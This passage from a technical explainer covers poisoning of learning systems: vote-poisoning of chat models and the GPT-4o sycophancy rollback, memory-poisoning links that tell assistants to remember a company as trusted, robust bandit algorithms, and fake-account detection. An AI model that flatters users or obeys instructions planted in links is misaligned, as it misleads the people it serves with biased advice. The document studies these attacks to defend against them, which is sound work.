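As far as anyone has reported, the votes were genuine. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the model learned to give more such answers. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

It is unclear how much of the change came from votes, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. But the case does show how such a fault can pass a company's checks. Results looked good in automated evaluations and in a small user trial. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model trained to get thumbs-up votes was likely to do well in it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included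 no test for flattery, and the company released the update anyway.

The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. The company could act quickly because users noticed the flattery at once. A false claim about an obscure subject might go unnoticed for much longer.

### What can be proved about poisoned votes

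An attacker who votes week after week can see how the assistant changes and adapt the attack. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the damage such an attacker can do. It assumes that each new training example has a fixed chance of being poisoned, and that the attacker knows the current state of the model and everything that has happened so far.

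Their method uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. The limit is

average damage ≤ maximum of (current damage + expected change in λ at the next update)

where the maximum covers every state of the model and every poisoned example the attacker could add. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel out. The average of the quantity in brackets is then the average damage, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. Any suitable λ gives a valid limit, so the team searches for one that makes it as low as possible.

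Bose and colleagues tested the method on a reward model trained with HelpSteer, a public collection of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, an older language model, turned each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and the reward model predicted the rating as a weighted sum of them. Poor training settings left the reward model open to attack, while better ones gave a much lower limit. An operator could use the limit to choose how fast a simple reward model learns and how strongly training keeps its weights small.

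The guarantee covers only simple estimates and linear models, so it doesn't extend to a modern chat assistant. It also limits only the average damage over the cases the operator chooses to measure. If those cases are ordinary traffic, the limit could be low even though the model is wrong about one company or one animal.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider an attacker who can edit a stored set of preference pairs and reverses some of the recorded choices. This applies the older model of altered rewards to votes. They study DPO for a simple class of models in which a weighted sum of features determines each answer's probability. For these models, reversing a given choice pushes training in the same direction by the same amount, whatever state the model is in. The attacker has to find a set of reversals whose pushes add up to the change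 they want.

This leads to a minimum number of reversals:

reversals ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the genuine data would pull the model away from the attacker's version. If G is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 50 choices. The paper also gives conditions under which no set of K reversals can produce the attacker's exact model. A data set that meets any of these conditions is safe from that attack, but one that meets none isn't necessarily vulnerable.

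The team created a target model by reversing seven of 50 real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, and both of the paper's methods found those seven. The test shows that an attacker can quickly find an effective set of reversals. Because the target was built from seven reversals, the test doesn't show that seven would be enough for every aim.

Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and others, which found that an attacker who can only add pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the data set. That seems to conflict with the attack by Hillel and colleagues, which worked with 100 votes among 10,000. The results probably differ because the theory is about forcing the whole model to match a target, whereas Hillel and colleagues changed a model's answers on one subject.

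### False entries in one user's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant entries in this memory, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a button to summarise a page, and the button's link also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Despite its name, the practice involves no votes or training, and if an attempt works, it affects only the person who clicked.

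Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Microsoft says the success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. The count doesn't measure how many people received biased advice.

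A poisoned memory is much simpler to fix than a poisoned vote. The user can delete it from the list of saved memories, whereas a false vote that has changed the model affects everyone until the company retrains or replaces the model. Microsoft also filters known instruction patterns and separates the user's own requests from outside text.

Someone whose assistant recommends a company because of a planted memory may sincerely give the answer a thumbs-up. If the platform trains on that vote, the assistant could become biased toward the company for other users too. A platform can avoid this by excluding votes on answers that drew on saved memories from training.

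### Safeguards for votes

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences, so the case for the following safeguards rests mainly on how the attack works.

A cap on votes per account is the easiest defense to add. If a platform counts at most five votes from each account in a training round, 200 false votes require 40 accounts. Verifying those by phone would cost about $10 at the average US price in the Cambridge index, so the cap would stop a user with one account but not someone willing to buy more. A second cap, on the total weight of votes about any one claim, would also limit a group. It should be a fixed number, not a percentage, because adding ordinary votes did little to weaken the attack. In the experiment, 100 poisoned votes were enough for a clear effect, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a large commercial model.

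The platform can also keep prompts chosen by voters out of factual training. It could learn tone and length from votes, but take facts only from sources and questions that its staff have selected. A milder version discards votes on answers that mostly repeat statements from the user's prompt, since the attack used prompts that supplied the false statement. Under either rule, the platform would lose some corrections from users who vote to fix real errors. Meta already uses separate sets of prompts for its three rewards, but it did so to balance the rewards and did not test whether this protects against false votes.

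Checks on held-out facts, using questions the platform keeps out of training, have the most supporting evidence. A general knowledge test is not enough. When Hillel and colleagues put false claims directly into the training data, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice trials, yet its score on a general test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Questions about the specific claims easily revealed the change, but the team already knew which claims to ask about.

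An operator doesn't know in advance what an attacker has targeted, so it can base its test questions on the votes. It can list claims that appear in popular answers but that the previous model rejected, then ask the new model about them in both multiple-choice and open questions. For code, it can scan the new model's solutions for known insecure patterns. To test these checks, it can add votes for a harmless invented fact to a copy of its data, tune a copy of the model on that data, and ask staff who don't know the fact to find it.

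## Choosing a learner that tolerates corrupted rewards

With an ordinary learner, an intruder who erases a few hundred clicks can keep the two-headline page losing clicks for as long as it runs, so the damage grows with the platform's lifetime. A corruption-robust learner is one whose loss grows with the amount of corruption instead:

regret ≤ regret without an attack + (some multiple of C)

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this aim. C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any item's reward in each round, so one false click adds at most 1. Unlike account filtering, this approach doesn't require working out which records are false.

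### Wider intervals for a known budget

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a close relative of UCB. The learner shows all the items in turn and puts a confidence interval around each item's average reward. When one item's interval lies wholly below another's, the learner drops the lower item for good. This is efficient, but an attacker who corrupts roughly the first log T rounds can get the best item dropped.

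If the operator knows an upper limit on the corruption, it can widen the intervals to allow for it. With 99% Hoeffding intervals, the distance from the average to either end becomes

√(log 200 / 2n) + C/n

where n is the number of times the page has shown the item. The first term covers ordinary sampling error. The second is the furthest that C units of false reward can move an average of n rewards.

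Suppose the two headlines' recorded averages are 0.10 and 0.08. Their intervals stop overlapping once each extends no more than 0.01 from its average. That takes 5.3 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500, showings of each headline without an allowance for corruption, and about 74,400 if the operator allows for 300 fake interactions per headline.

| Fake interactions allowed for, per headline | Showings needed of each headline | Clicks lost by showing B meanwhile |
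|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,500 | 530 |
| 100 | 44,200 | 880 |
| 300 | 74,400 | 1,490 |
| 1,000 | 166,000 | 3,330 |
| 3,000 | 403,000 | 8,070 |
| 4,400 | 562,000 | 11,240 |

The last row is the size of attack that makes UCB almost stop showing headline A when A has had 100 genuine showings. A learner set to tolerate that attack would alternate between the headlines for all of the first million readers, losing 10,000 clicks. A successful attack would lose the operator about 20,000. If clicks are all that matter, the operator should choose this much tolerance only if it thinks such an attack is at least about as likely as not.

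These figures are optimistic in two ways. They hold only if the recorded averages match the true click rates, but each average could be off by the full width of its interval. To be sure of separating the headlines even then, the learner needs intervals half as wide, which takes about 106,000 showings of each headline, or 209,000 with the allowance for 300 fakes. The 99% also applies only to a single check. A learner that checks after every reader has many more chances to make a mistake, so it needs wider intervals.

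### Parallel learners for an unknown budget

Because few operators know how many false rewards to expect, Lykouris and colleagues run several elimination learners in parallel and assign each visitor to one at random. In the version that later work on ranking adopted, the first learner gets half the visitors, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Learners that get few visitors also get few fake visitors.

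The table shows what happens if 300 of a million readers are fake. The last column uses the 26,500 showings per headline from the first row of the previous table.

| Learner | Share of readers | Fake readers it receives, on average | Readers the page needs before this learner can separate the headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 150 | 106,000 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 38 | 424,000 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 9 | 1.7 million |
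| 9 | 1/512 | 0.6 | 27 million |

The fast learners choose an item early but may be wrong. The slow ones are more reliable, and when one of them drops an item, every faster learner has to drop it too. A fast learner that has wrongly dropped headline A will keep showing B until a slower one rules B out.

The first learner slow enough to avoid most of the corruption gets about one visitor in C, so the page may need about C times as many visitors to learn the right answer. This wait is why the regret bound multiplies C by the number of items K and by the sum of 1/gap over the inferior items, along with some logarithms. With two headlines and a gap of 0.02, the multiplier is 2 × 50, so each unit of corruption could lose the page about 100 clicks before counting the logarithms.

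### Re-estimation without permanent exclusion

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced that multiplier from 100 to 2. Their algorithm, BARBAR, does not need to know C either. Its name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse", an arm being the usual term for an option. It works in periods called epochs:

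1. Each epoch is roughly four times as long as the one before.
2. The learner looks at how far each item trailed the leader in the previous epoch, and plans a number of showings proportional to 1/gap².
3. For each visitor, it picks an item at random in those proportions.
4. At the end of the epoch, it computes new averages from that epoch alone and ignores everything earlier.

Suppose false visits make headline A look 0.08 worse than B. The learner shows A less often in the next epoch but does not drop it. If most of the visits A then gets are genuine, its new average recovers, and the learner restores its share in the following epoch.

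Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, corruption in an epoch moves an item's average reward by no more than twice the total change to the rewards, divided by the number of rounds in the epoch. In an epoch of 300,000 readers, 300 false responses can move the average by at most 0.002. Keeping it 0.02 too low would take at least 3,000 false responses in that epoch and about four times as many in the next.

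The resulting regret is of order

KC + the sum over inferior items of (log T)/gap, times a smaller logarithm

Here the corruption adds to the ordinary loss instead of multiplying it. Gupta and colleagues also construct a case in which BARBAR loses an amount proportional to KC, so a better proof could not remove the factor K from this algorithm's bound.

BARBAR is too slow for practical use with its published settings because they include a multiplier of 1,024, which is convenient for the proof. With the allowed chance of failure set to 1%, BARBAR would split the first 30 million or so readers evenly between the two headlines, because until then its estimate of the gap can't fall as low as 0.02. A smaller multiplier would speed it up, but the proof wouldn't cover that setting, so the operator would have to test it on a copy of its own data.

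BARBAR also uses the recorded rewards to set the length of each epoch, so an attacker can manipulate the lengths too. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) presents BARBAT, which fixes the lengths in advance and gives any spare showings to the item with the highest average reward in the previous epoch.

### Ranked lists with fake users

None of these designs transfers directly to a shop's search results. The shop can't stop showing a product, because every product has to appear somewhere in the list. It can't choose which products get feedback either, since shoppers decide how far down to read.

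Golrezaei and colleagues calculate how few fake users can defeat an ordinary learner. In their example, shoppers look only at the top product. Everyone who sees the better product clicks on it, and half of those who see the other one click. With T shoppers, about 4 log² T early fake users, or 760 for a million shoppers, can leave UCB with the worse product on top and make its regret proportional to T. The standard ranking versions of UCB fail too, because they reduce to plain UCB in this example.

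Their first remedy, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), applies when the shop knows a limit F on the number of fake users. FAR doesn't try to estimate every click rate accurately. It only has to learn which product in each pair is better:

1. For each product, it records how many shoppers looked at it and what share of them clicked.
2. It puts an interval around that share, widened by F divided by the number of looks.
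3. When one product's interval lies wholly below another's, it records that the second product beats the first.
4. It ranks the products in an order consistent with all recorded wins. Where the wins leave a choice, the product with the least feedback goes higher.

The last rule stops a product from staying low just because nobody has looked at it. For a fixed set of products with clear gaps between them, FAR's regret is of order log T + F. The full bound multiplies F by the square of the number of products, so it is much weaker for a large catalogue.

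FAR's intervals are wide because they have to hold for every product in every round. On the two-headline page, with a million readers and F at 300, the intervals separate after about 355,000 showings of each headline if the averages are accurate. By then the page has lost about 7,100 clicks. Most of that loss comes from checking so often, since FAR would need about 297,000 showings of each headline even with F at zero. The proof guarantees separation only after 4.75 million showings of each headline, more than a page with a million readers can provide.

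The second remedy, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), is for shops that don't know F. It combines FAR's pairwise comparisons with the parallel learners of Lykouris and colleagues. Slow learners pass their conclusions down to faster ones, as before. Faster learners also send feedback up, at a reduced weight, so the slow learners don't have to rely only on their own few shoppers. If a learner's recorded wins form a circle, such as products 1 and 6 each beating the other, FORC discards that learner and every faster one.

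Golrezaei and colleagues summarise FORC's regret as order F log T. The full bound also has a log² T term, which dominates when there are few fake users or none.

They tested both algorithms on ten simulated products and two million shoppers, who looked at the top four positions. About 19,800 of the shoppers, or 1%, were fake. These fake users made up three in four of the earliest visitors, so the attack ended after about 26,000 visits. They promoted the sixth and seventh best products.

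A standard ranking version of UCB soon put those two products in the top four and kept them there. It did better than FAR and FORC at first, because it settled on a ranking sooner, but its loss kept growing while theirs levelled off. In one typical run, FORC's fastest learner had drawn false conclusions by the 50,000th shopper. By the 150,000th, FORC's fourth learner had established that product 1 beat product 6. That contradicted the fastest learner, which FORC then discarded.

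FORC also did better than FAR, even though FAR used information about the number of fake users. This is encouraging for operators that can't estimate F, but the team ran FAR with only half the true number and also narrowed FORC's allowance, so neither was quite the algorithm in the proofs. The products' click rates were at least 0.02 apart, and Golrezaei and colleagues expect real ones to be lower and closer together. It would then take fewer fake clicks to change the order, though each mistake would do less harm.

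An operator looking for newer methods should search under more than one name. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) claims to be the first work on robust learners for the cascade model, but Golrezaei and colleagues had already analysed a version of that model under the name "product ranking".

### Limits that no learner can avoid

Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner whose regret is logarithmic when nobody attacks it can't also make its regret independent of C. For any exponent a between 0 and 1, some attack with corruption of order Tᵃ causes such a learner regret of at least order Tᵃ, with constant probability. For example, corruption of order √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds, can cause regret of order √T.

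For linear bandits, which predict rewards from d features of each item, the lower bound is of order

d√T + dC

according to Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. A simple case shows where dC comes from. Suppose a shop has d unrelated products, only one of which anyone wants, and an intruder can erase that product's first C sales. Until the shop has offered it more than C times, it looks just like the others. The shop doesn't know which product the intruder is hiding, so it has to offer each of them about C times.

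With ten features and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000. The second term, which comes from the attack, is just as large when corruption is 1,000, and larger above that.

This lower bound assumes what Di and Gu call strong corruption, in which the attacker sees the learner's choice before deciding whether to alter the reward. The guarantees of Lykouris and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues cover only weak corruption, in which the attacker must choose the false reward for every item before the learner makes its random choice. Someone editing a log is a strong attacker, while a fake visitor to the two-headline page is a weak one because the page records a result for whichever headline appears.

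With star ratings, however, a fake diner can keep opening the restaurant app until the rival restaurant appears, and only then leave one star. If the app records nothing for the other visits, the diner is in effect a strong attacker, so an operator can't assume that fake users always belong in the easier category.

Strong corruption is especially harmful to learners that choose items at random and correct for it by giving extra weight to rewards from rarely shown items. If an item has a 1% chance of appearing, each reward for it, true or false, is multiplied by 100. Di and Gu designed a learner without this weakness for the harder case in which genuine rewards may also change in any way from round to round. Its bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound had √(d³T) in place of d√T, which is about three times as large with ten features. The learner requires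 the value of C in advance, and the version for unlimited sets of items is too slow to compute.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) deals with rewards that are sometimes extreme, as order values can be. Its learner uses the Huber loss, which penalises small errors by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size. This limits how far a single record can move the estimates. The learner also gives a record less weight when the corruption budget is large or when it has little data on that kind of item.

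This method does a fixed amount of work per round, while an earlier one had to go back over all past records after every round. When the noise has finite variance, the method's regret matches the lower bound for linear bandits up to logarithmic factors. Corruption can add more regret when the noise is more prone to extreme values. If the variance is infinite but the average of the noise's absolute value to the power 1.5 is finite, the corruption term grows by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 over a million rounds. Clicks can't take extreme values, so a platform that learns only from clicks doesn't need a method designed for such noise.

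### Harm that regret does not measure

If an attacker hides one of two equally popular headlines, the learner's regret stays at zero, but the writer of the hidden headline loses every reader. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore adds a fairness rule for learners that use information about each visitor. In every round and for every kind of visitor, the learner may give one item a higher chance of appearing than another only if the first item's true expected reward for that kind of visitor is higher.

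A corruption budget C that hardly grows with the number of rounds T can provably cause unfair choices in a constant share of rounds without changing the order of regret. For linear rewards, a robust learner can keep the fairness guarantee with regret of order log² T + C, which is the best possible. Even without corruption, fairness raises the order of regret from log T to log² T (from about 14 to 191 over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors), because a fair learner has to keep randomising until it has good evidence that one item is better.

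Auditors may also want to know the click rates themselves, with reliable margins of error. Standard margins can be wrong when a bandit algorithm collected the data. In *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) modify Exp3, the worst-case learner that picks items at random, to keep each item's share of showings predictable. Standard margins then remain valid if corruption grows more slowly than √T. The modification makes regret larger by logarithmic factors, and Halder and colleagues prove that no learner with regret of order √T can have this kind of stability.

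### Verified rewards

Rangi and others (2022) studied another approach, in which the learner can check a limited number of rewards against a source that the attacker can't alter. Under the elimination rule, a learner that compares the two headlines only on verified responses needs about 26,500 for each, whether the attacker adds 300 false visits or three million. In general, the number needed grows like log T divided by the square of the gap and doesn't depend on C, so a limited number of checks is enough.

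That is about 5% of a million readers. Larger gaps take far fewer checks. A restaurant averaging 4.4 stars and one averaging 4.0 are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so about 1,060 verified ratings of each would be enough to tell them apart. Fewer would probably do, since ratings usually vary less than Hoeffding's formula allows for. Few restaurants get that many verified ratings, so an app may be able to use them only to find the clearly bad restaurants, not to rank the good ones precisely.

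The platform has to choose which responses to verify before it sees them. If it checks only clicks, it will miss false visits that don't include a click. The choice should also be random and secret, or the attacker will avoid the visits that the platform checks.

What counts as verified depends on the product, and every candidate has a weakness:

| Possible verified reward | What it excludes | What can still get through |
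|---|---|---|
| An order that the platform's own courier delivered and nobody refunded in time | Invented and cancelled orders | A restaurant buying from itself |
| A rating tied to such an order | Ratings from people who never ordered | Praise that the restaurant paid for |
| Responses from a panel of customers whose identity the platform has checked | Fake accounts | A difference between the panel's tastes and other customers' |
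| Scores from trained staff | Most outside manipulation | A difference between what staff value and what customers like |

A smaller number of checks can help an operator choose F. Suppose it thoroughly investigates 1,000 visits picked at random and finds no fakes. It can then be 95% confident that fakes make up less than 0.3% of visits, or 3,000 in a million. Allowing for 3,000 fake interactions per headline would take 403,000 showings of each, so the operator may prefer to check more visits and lower that limit.

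### What tolerance costs

Slower learning matters most for items that don't last. A shop that sells the same kettle for three years has time to wait for a robust learner to choose. But if a news story gets 50,000 readers before it goes stale, a robust learner would alternate between two headlines until the story was over. Each headline would get about 25,000 showings, and even a learner that makes no allowance for fakes needs 26,500 of each.

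Robust learners also respond slowly to real changes. One of Lykouris and colleagues' examples of corruption is building work that puts diners off the restaurant next door. A learner designed to ignore such a disturbance will also be slow to adjust if the restaurant hires a worse cook. Elimination never tries a dropped item again. FAR never deletes a recorded win, so if later evidence contradicts it, the recorded wins form a cycle and FAR returns an arbitrary ranking. BARBAR retests everything, but each epoch lasts about three times as long as all the earlier ones together, so after three years of data the next full reassessment could take nine years.

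Capping the length of the epochs would let the learner keep up with changing tastes, but an attacker would then need only a fixed number of false responses per epoch to keep an item suppressed. The guarantee that loss depends on C and not on the platform's lifetime would no longer hold.

The guarantees also become useless when a fixed share of traffic is corrupt, because C then grows in proportion to T. For the two headlines, the corruption term in Gupta and colleagues' guarantee is 2C before constant factors. If 1% of visits are corrupt, that term allows a loss of 0.02 clicks per reader, as much as the page would lose by showing B to everyone.

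At about 2%, fake visitors can make the two recorded click rates equal. No learner using only those records can then determine which headline real readers prefer, however long it runs or however cautious it is. The operator has to identify which visits are fake or verify enough genuine ones.

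## Detecting false interactions and repairing what was learned

Identifying fake visits takes time, and a learner that updates every few minutes will have acted on some false rewards before anyone notices them. The operator therefore needs a way to repair the learner as well as detect attacks.

### Signs in accounts, items and the learner's choices

Detection usually starts with account records. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company's software checks every review before it appears, looking at the reviewer's ties to other accounts, sign-in activity, review history and any reports of abuse. Staff then investigate cases that need more evidence. For a hijacked account, a sudden change in activity is more informative than the account's age or past reviews.

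An item can look suspicious even when every account seems normal. Suppose one in 20 clicks on a restaurant in the fictional app usually leads to an order. If the restaurant gets 800 clicks in a day and half are fake, it will receive about 20 orders instead of 40. A total that low would happen by chance on less than one day in a thousand. A price rise or a widely shared photo could also lower the ratio of orders to clicks, so the operator should rule those out first. A broken payment page would lower it for every restaurant, not just the one targeted by fake clicks. Amazon similarly checks whether a seller with suspicious reviews has bought advertising, which can bring in extra genuine reviews.

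False visits meant to push an item down the rankings lower its click rate, but the people who do click still order as often as before. The operator can compare the item's click rate among customers with a long record of delivered orders with its rate among everyone else. A large gap that appears overnight is worth investigating.

An operator can also look for problems in the learner's choices. It can train a second copy of the learner on responses from its most trusted accounts and look for items that the two copies rank very differently. It can also leave out small groups of accounts and see what changes. In the six-customer rating table, leaving out the steakhouse owner's two accounts lowers Ana's predicted rating for the steakhouse from 4.1 to 3.0. The operator should review accounts when so few of them determine what a customer sees.

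Complaints can arrive before any automatic alert. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, Walsh describes a sole trader whose Facebook rating fell from five stars to below three after 11 malicious reviews. His regular customers reported the reviews, but Facebook told them the reviews broke no rules.

### Groups that act together

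Facebook developed two of the best-documented detectors more than a decade ago. Both look for accounts that act on the same things at about the same time. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, described a system that searched for fake Likes on Facebook pages. It treated a group as suspicious if it met three conditions:

- the group had at least n accounts;
- those accounts had all liked the same m pages or more;
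- for each page, all their Likes fell within a short time window.

Each page had its own window, so the group's Likes for one page could come in January and those for another in March. The working version also allowed an account to miss a few pages. Finding every such group exactly would take too long on a network of a billion people, so the software started from randomly chosen Likes and repeatedly adjusted the set of pages and the windows to include more accounts.

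Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had found in February 2013, and concluded that all 22 had used deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In the other 17, attackers had taken control of real people's accounts or tricked their owners, most often through malicious browser extensions. Facebook removed some of each account's Likes from the past month and blocked it from liking pages for the next month, instead of closing all the accounts, which would have punished many victims.

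SynchroTrap extended the idea to actions that people can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, counted two actions as a match if they involved the same target or internet address and happened within a set time, such as an hour. They then compared each pair of accounts over a longer period, such as a week:

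similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions by the two accounts

If two accounts each perform ten actions and eight match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. The software linked similar accounts and picked out the large groups these links formed.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's other defences had missed most of them. Security staff inspected random samples from each of five uses of the system and confirmed that between 99% and 100% of the sampled accounts were malicious. This measures precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and doesn't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

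Cao and colleagues invalidated only those actions that matched the rest of the group, so the owner of a hijacked account could keep her own Likes. They also acted only on groups of about 200 or more accounts, because groups that large were almost entirely malicious. The restaurant app couldn't use that threshold, since five accounts are enough to hide a restaurant there. It also couldn't wait for SynchroTrap's weekly comparison, which took about 15 hours to run, before learning from clicks.

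*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) later generalised the approach by linking accounts through any behaviour they share. These links show only coordination, so the operator still has to distinguish genuine fans from fake accounts.

### Shared reviewers and machine-written reviews

Sellers who buy reviews recruit from a pool much smaller than Amazon's millions of ordinary customers, so their products tend to have reviewers in common. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this pattern could identify the sellers, using the products from *The Market for Fake Reviews* whose sellers bought reviews and the products that competed with them.

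The team built a network in which two products are linked if the same person has reviewed both. For each product, they measured how many reviewers it shared with other products, how central it was, and how densely its neighbours were linked to one another. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Evidence used | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
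|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar records | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 34% | 21% |
| All combined | 83% | 12% |

Shared reviewers were the best single kind of evidence for identifying sellers who bought reviews, and are hard to disguise. Review text produced the fewest false alarms, so an operator that mainly wants to avoid accusing honest sellers might prefer it. The false alarm rates may be somewhat overstated, because some of the competing products could also have bought reviews without the researchers noticing.

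More recent work suggests that outsiders can find this pattern too. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to find 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products they had also seen in recruitment groups. In a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, nearly 20% of five-star reviews were part of a pattern that suggested organised recruitment.

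Amazon, by contrast, claims that more than 99% of the products its customers view have only authentic reviews. The figures measure different things, and a review can fit a suspicious pattern without being fake. Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile unless customers rarely view the products with suspicious reviews.

The text of a review is becoming weaker evidence of whether the review is real. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by language models. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. People were too suspicious of praise and especially poor at recognising fake complaints, while the models tended to classify reviews as real. Training a specialised detector may help, but *A General Method for Detecting Information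 Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models appear too quickly to collect sample reviews from all of them.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not reliably identify fake reviews, because an honest diner may use a chatbot to correct her spelling. Meng and colleagues recommend reliable purchase verification instead, though Amazon reviewers who are refunded for their purchases would still pass it.

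Language models may be more useful for judging behaviour. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent, then gives suspicious users less weight when training the recommender.

### Why most flagged accounts may be real

Suppose the restaurant app has a million accounts, of which 5,000 are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It flags 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 real ones, or 14,450 in all. Only 31% of the flagged accounts are fake, because real accounts far outnumber fake ones on the app.

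Lowering the rate of false alarms helps far more than catching the last few fakes:

| Real accounts wrongly flagged | Total accounts flagged | Share that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,450 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 5,495 | 82% |
| 0.01% | 4,600 | 98% |

SynchroTrap's results fit this pattern. If its samples were representative, about 9,000 of the two million accounts it flagged were false alarms. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, so the false alarm rate would be roughly 0.0015%.

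The same arithmetic applies to the Amazon classifier. About 36% of the products in the study had bought reviews, and at that rate about 79% of the products the combined classifier flagged would have bought reviews. In a catalogue where only 5% of products had them, the figure would fall to 27%. An operator should check what share of the test data was fake before relying on a detector's published accuracy.

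A second check can also help. If it were independent of the first and equally accurate, flagging only the accounts that fail both checks would catch about 4,050 fake accounts and only 100 real ones. But the app would miss 950 fakes instead of 500. If both checks used similar evidence, such as internet addresses, they would make many of the same mistakes, and adding the second would help much less.

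### Reducing an account's weight

Closing all 14,450 accounts would shut out 9,950 genuine customers. If they all appealed, reviewing the appeals would take about 1,700 hours, at ten minutes of staff time each. The mistakes would also affect some groups more than others. Students in one hall of residence may look coordinated because they share an internet address and order from the same pizzeria on the same evening. Discarding their ratings could distort the pizzeria's average as badly as an attack would. Automation makes such mistakes easier to miss. According to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*, software took down 90% of the fake reviews that Trustpilot removed in 2024.

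An operator can instead leave the accounts open and give their responses less weight. The table shows how much influence the fake accounts keep under different policies, measured in fully weighted accounts.

| Treatment of flagged accounts | Influence left to fake accounts | Real customers whose responses no longer count |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | 0 |
| Weight of 0.69, the chance that a flagged account is real | 3,600 | 0 |
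| Weight of 0.1 | 950 | 0 |
| Weight of 0 | 500 | 9,950 |

Weighting each account by its chance of being real gives little protection against fake accounts, although it seems fair. Giving suspected accounts a weight of 0.1 instead removes most of the fake accounts' influence, and the operator can restore a customer's full weight if further evidence clears her. The operator should still tell customers when it reduces their weight and let them appeal, because they are less likely to notice this than a closed account.

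He and colleagues similarly suggest that Amazon should lower a suspected seller's products in search results instead of banning the seller, partly because some suspected sellers would be innocent. Bans might also tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors. Lowering products in search results weakens that temptation but doesn't remove it, since a seller would still gain if a rival dropped down the page.

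If the app ignores the flagged accounts, the learner's corruption budget only has to cover the 500 fakes that the app missed. Suppose each fake can respond once to each of the two headlines on the news page. With widened intervals, the learner would need to show each headline about 102,000 times to tell them apart, compared with 629,000 times if it had to tolerate all 5,000 fakes. Detection therefore makes a robust learner practical on a page with a million readers. Limiting responses per account also matters, because the budget rises to 2,500 if each fake can respond five times instead of once.

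The figure of 500 is only as reliable as the assumption that the detector catches 90%. An operator can measure that rate by planting fake accounts, though a new kind of attack may be harder to catch.

### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose a page uses UCB to choose which headline to show, and headline A has received 10 clicks in 100 genuine showings. About 4,400 false visits then cause the page to stop showing A to readers. Half a million readers later, the operator identifies and deletes every false visit.

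After the deletion, A's average returns to 0.10. Its bonus of 1.5√(log t / N) rises to 0.54, because t is about 500,000 and N is back at 100. B's score is about 0.09, so the next reader sees A, and so do nearly all later readers. Deletion repairs the learner in this case, but the page has already lost about 10,000 clicks, and the writer of A has lost most of the roughly half a million readers.

Other learners don't recover by themselves. Active arm elimination never reconsiders a headline it has dropped, so the operator has to put A back. A new video that leaves a trial pool after a bad start may have the same problem. Even when the learner recovers, false records can still affect other parts of the site. If the site also has a "most read" list, B will stay near the top because half a million people saw it. Those clicks are genuine, so the operator shouldn't delete them, but it could rank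 the list by clicks per showing instead of total clicks.

### Replaying the log and restoring an earlier learner

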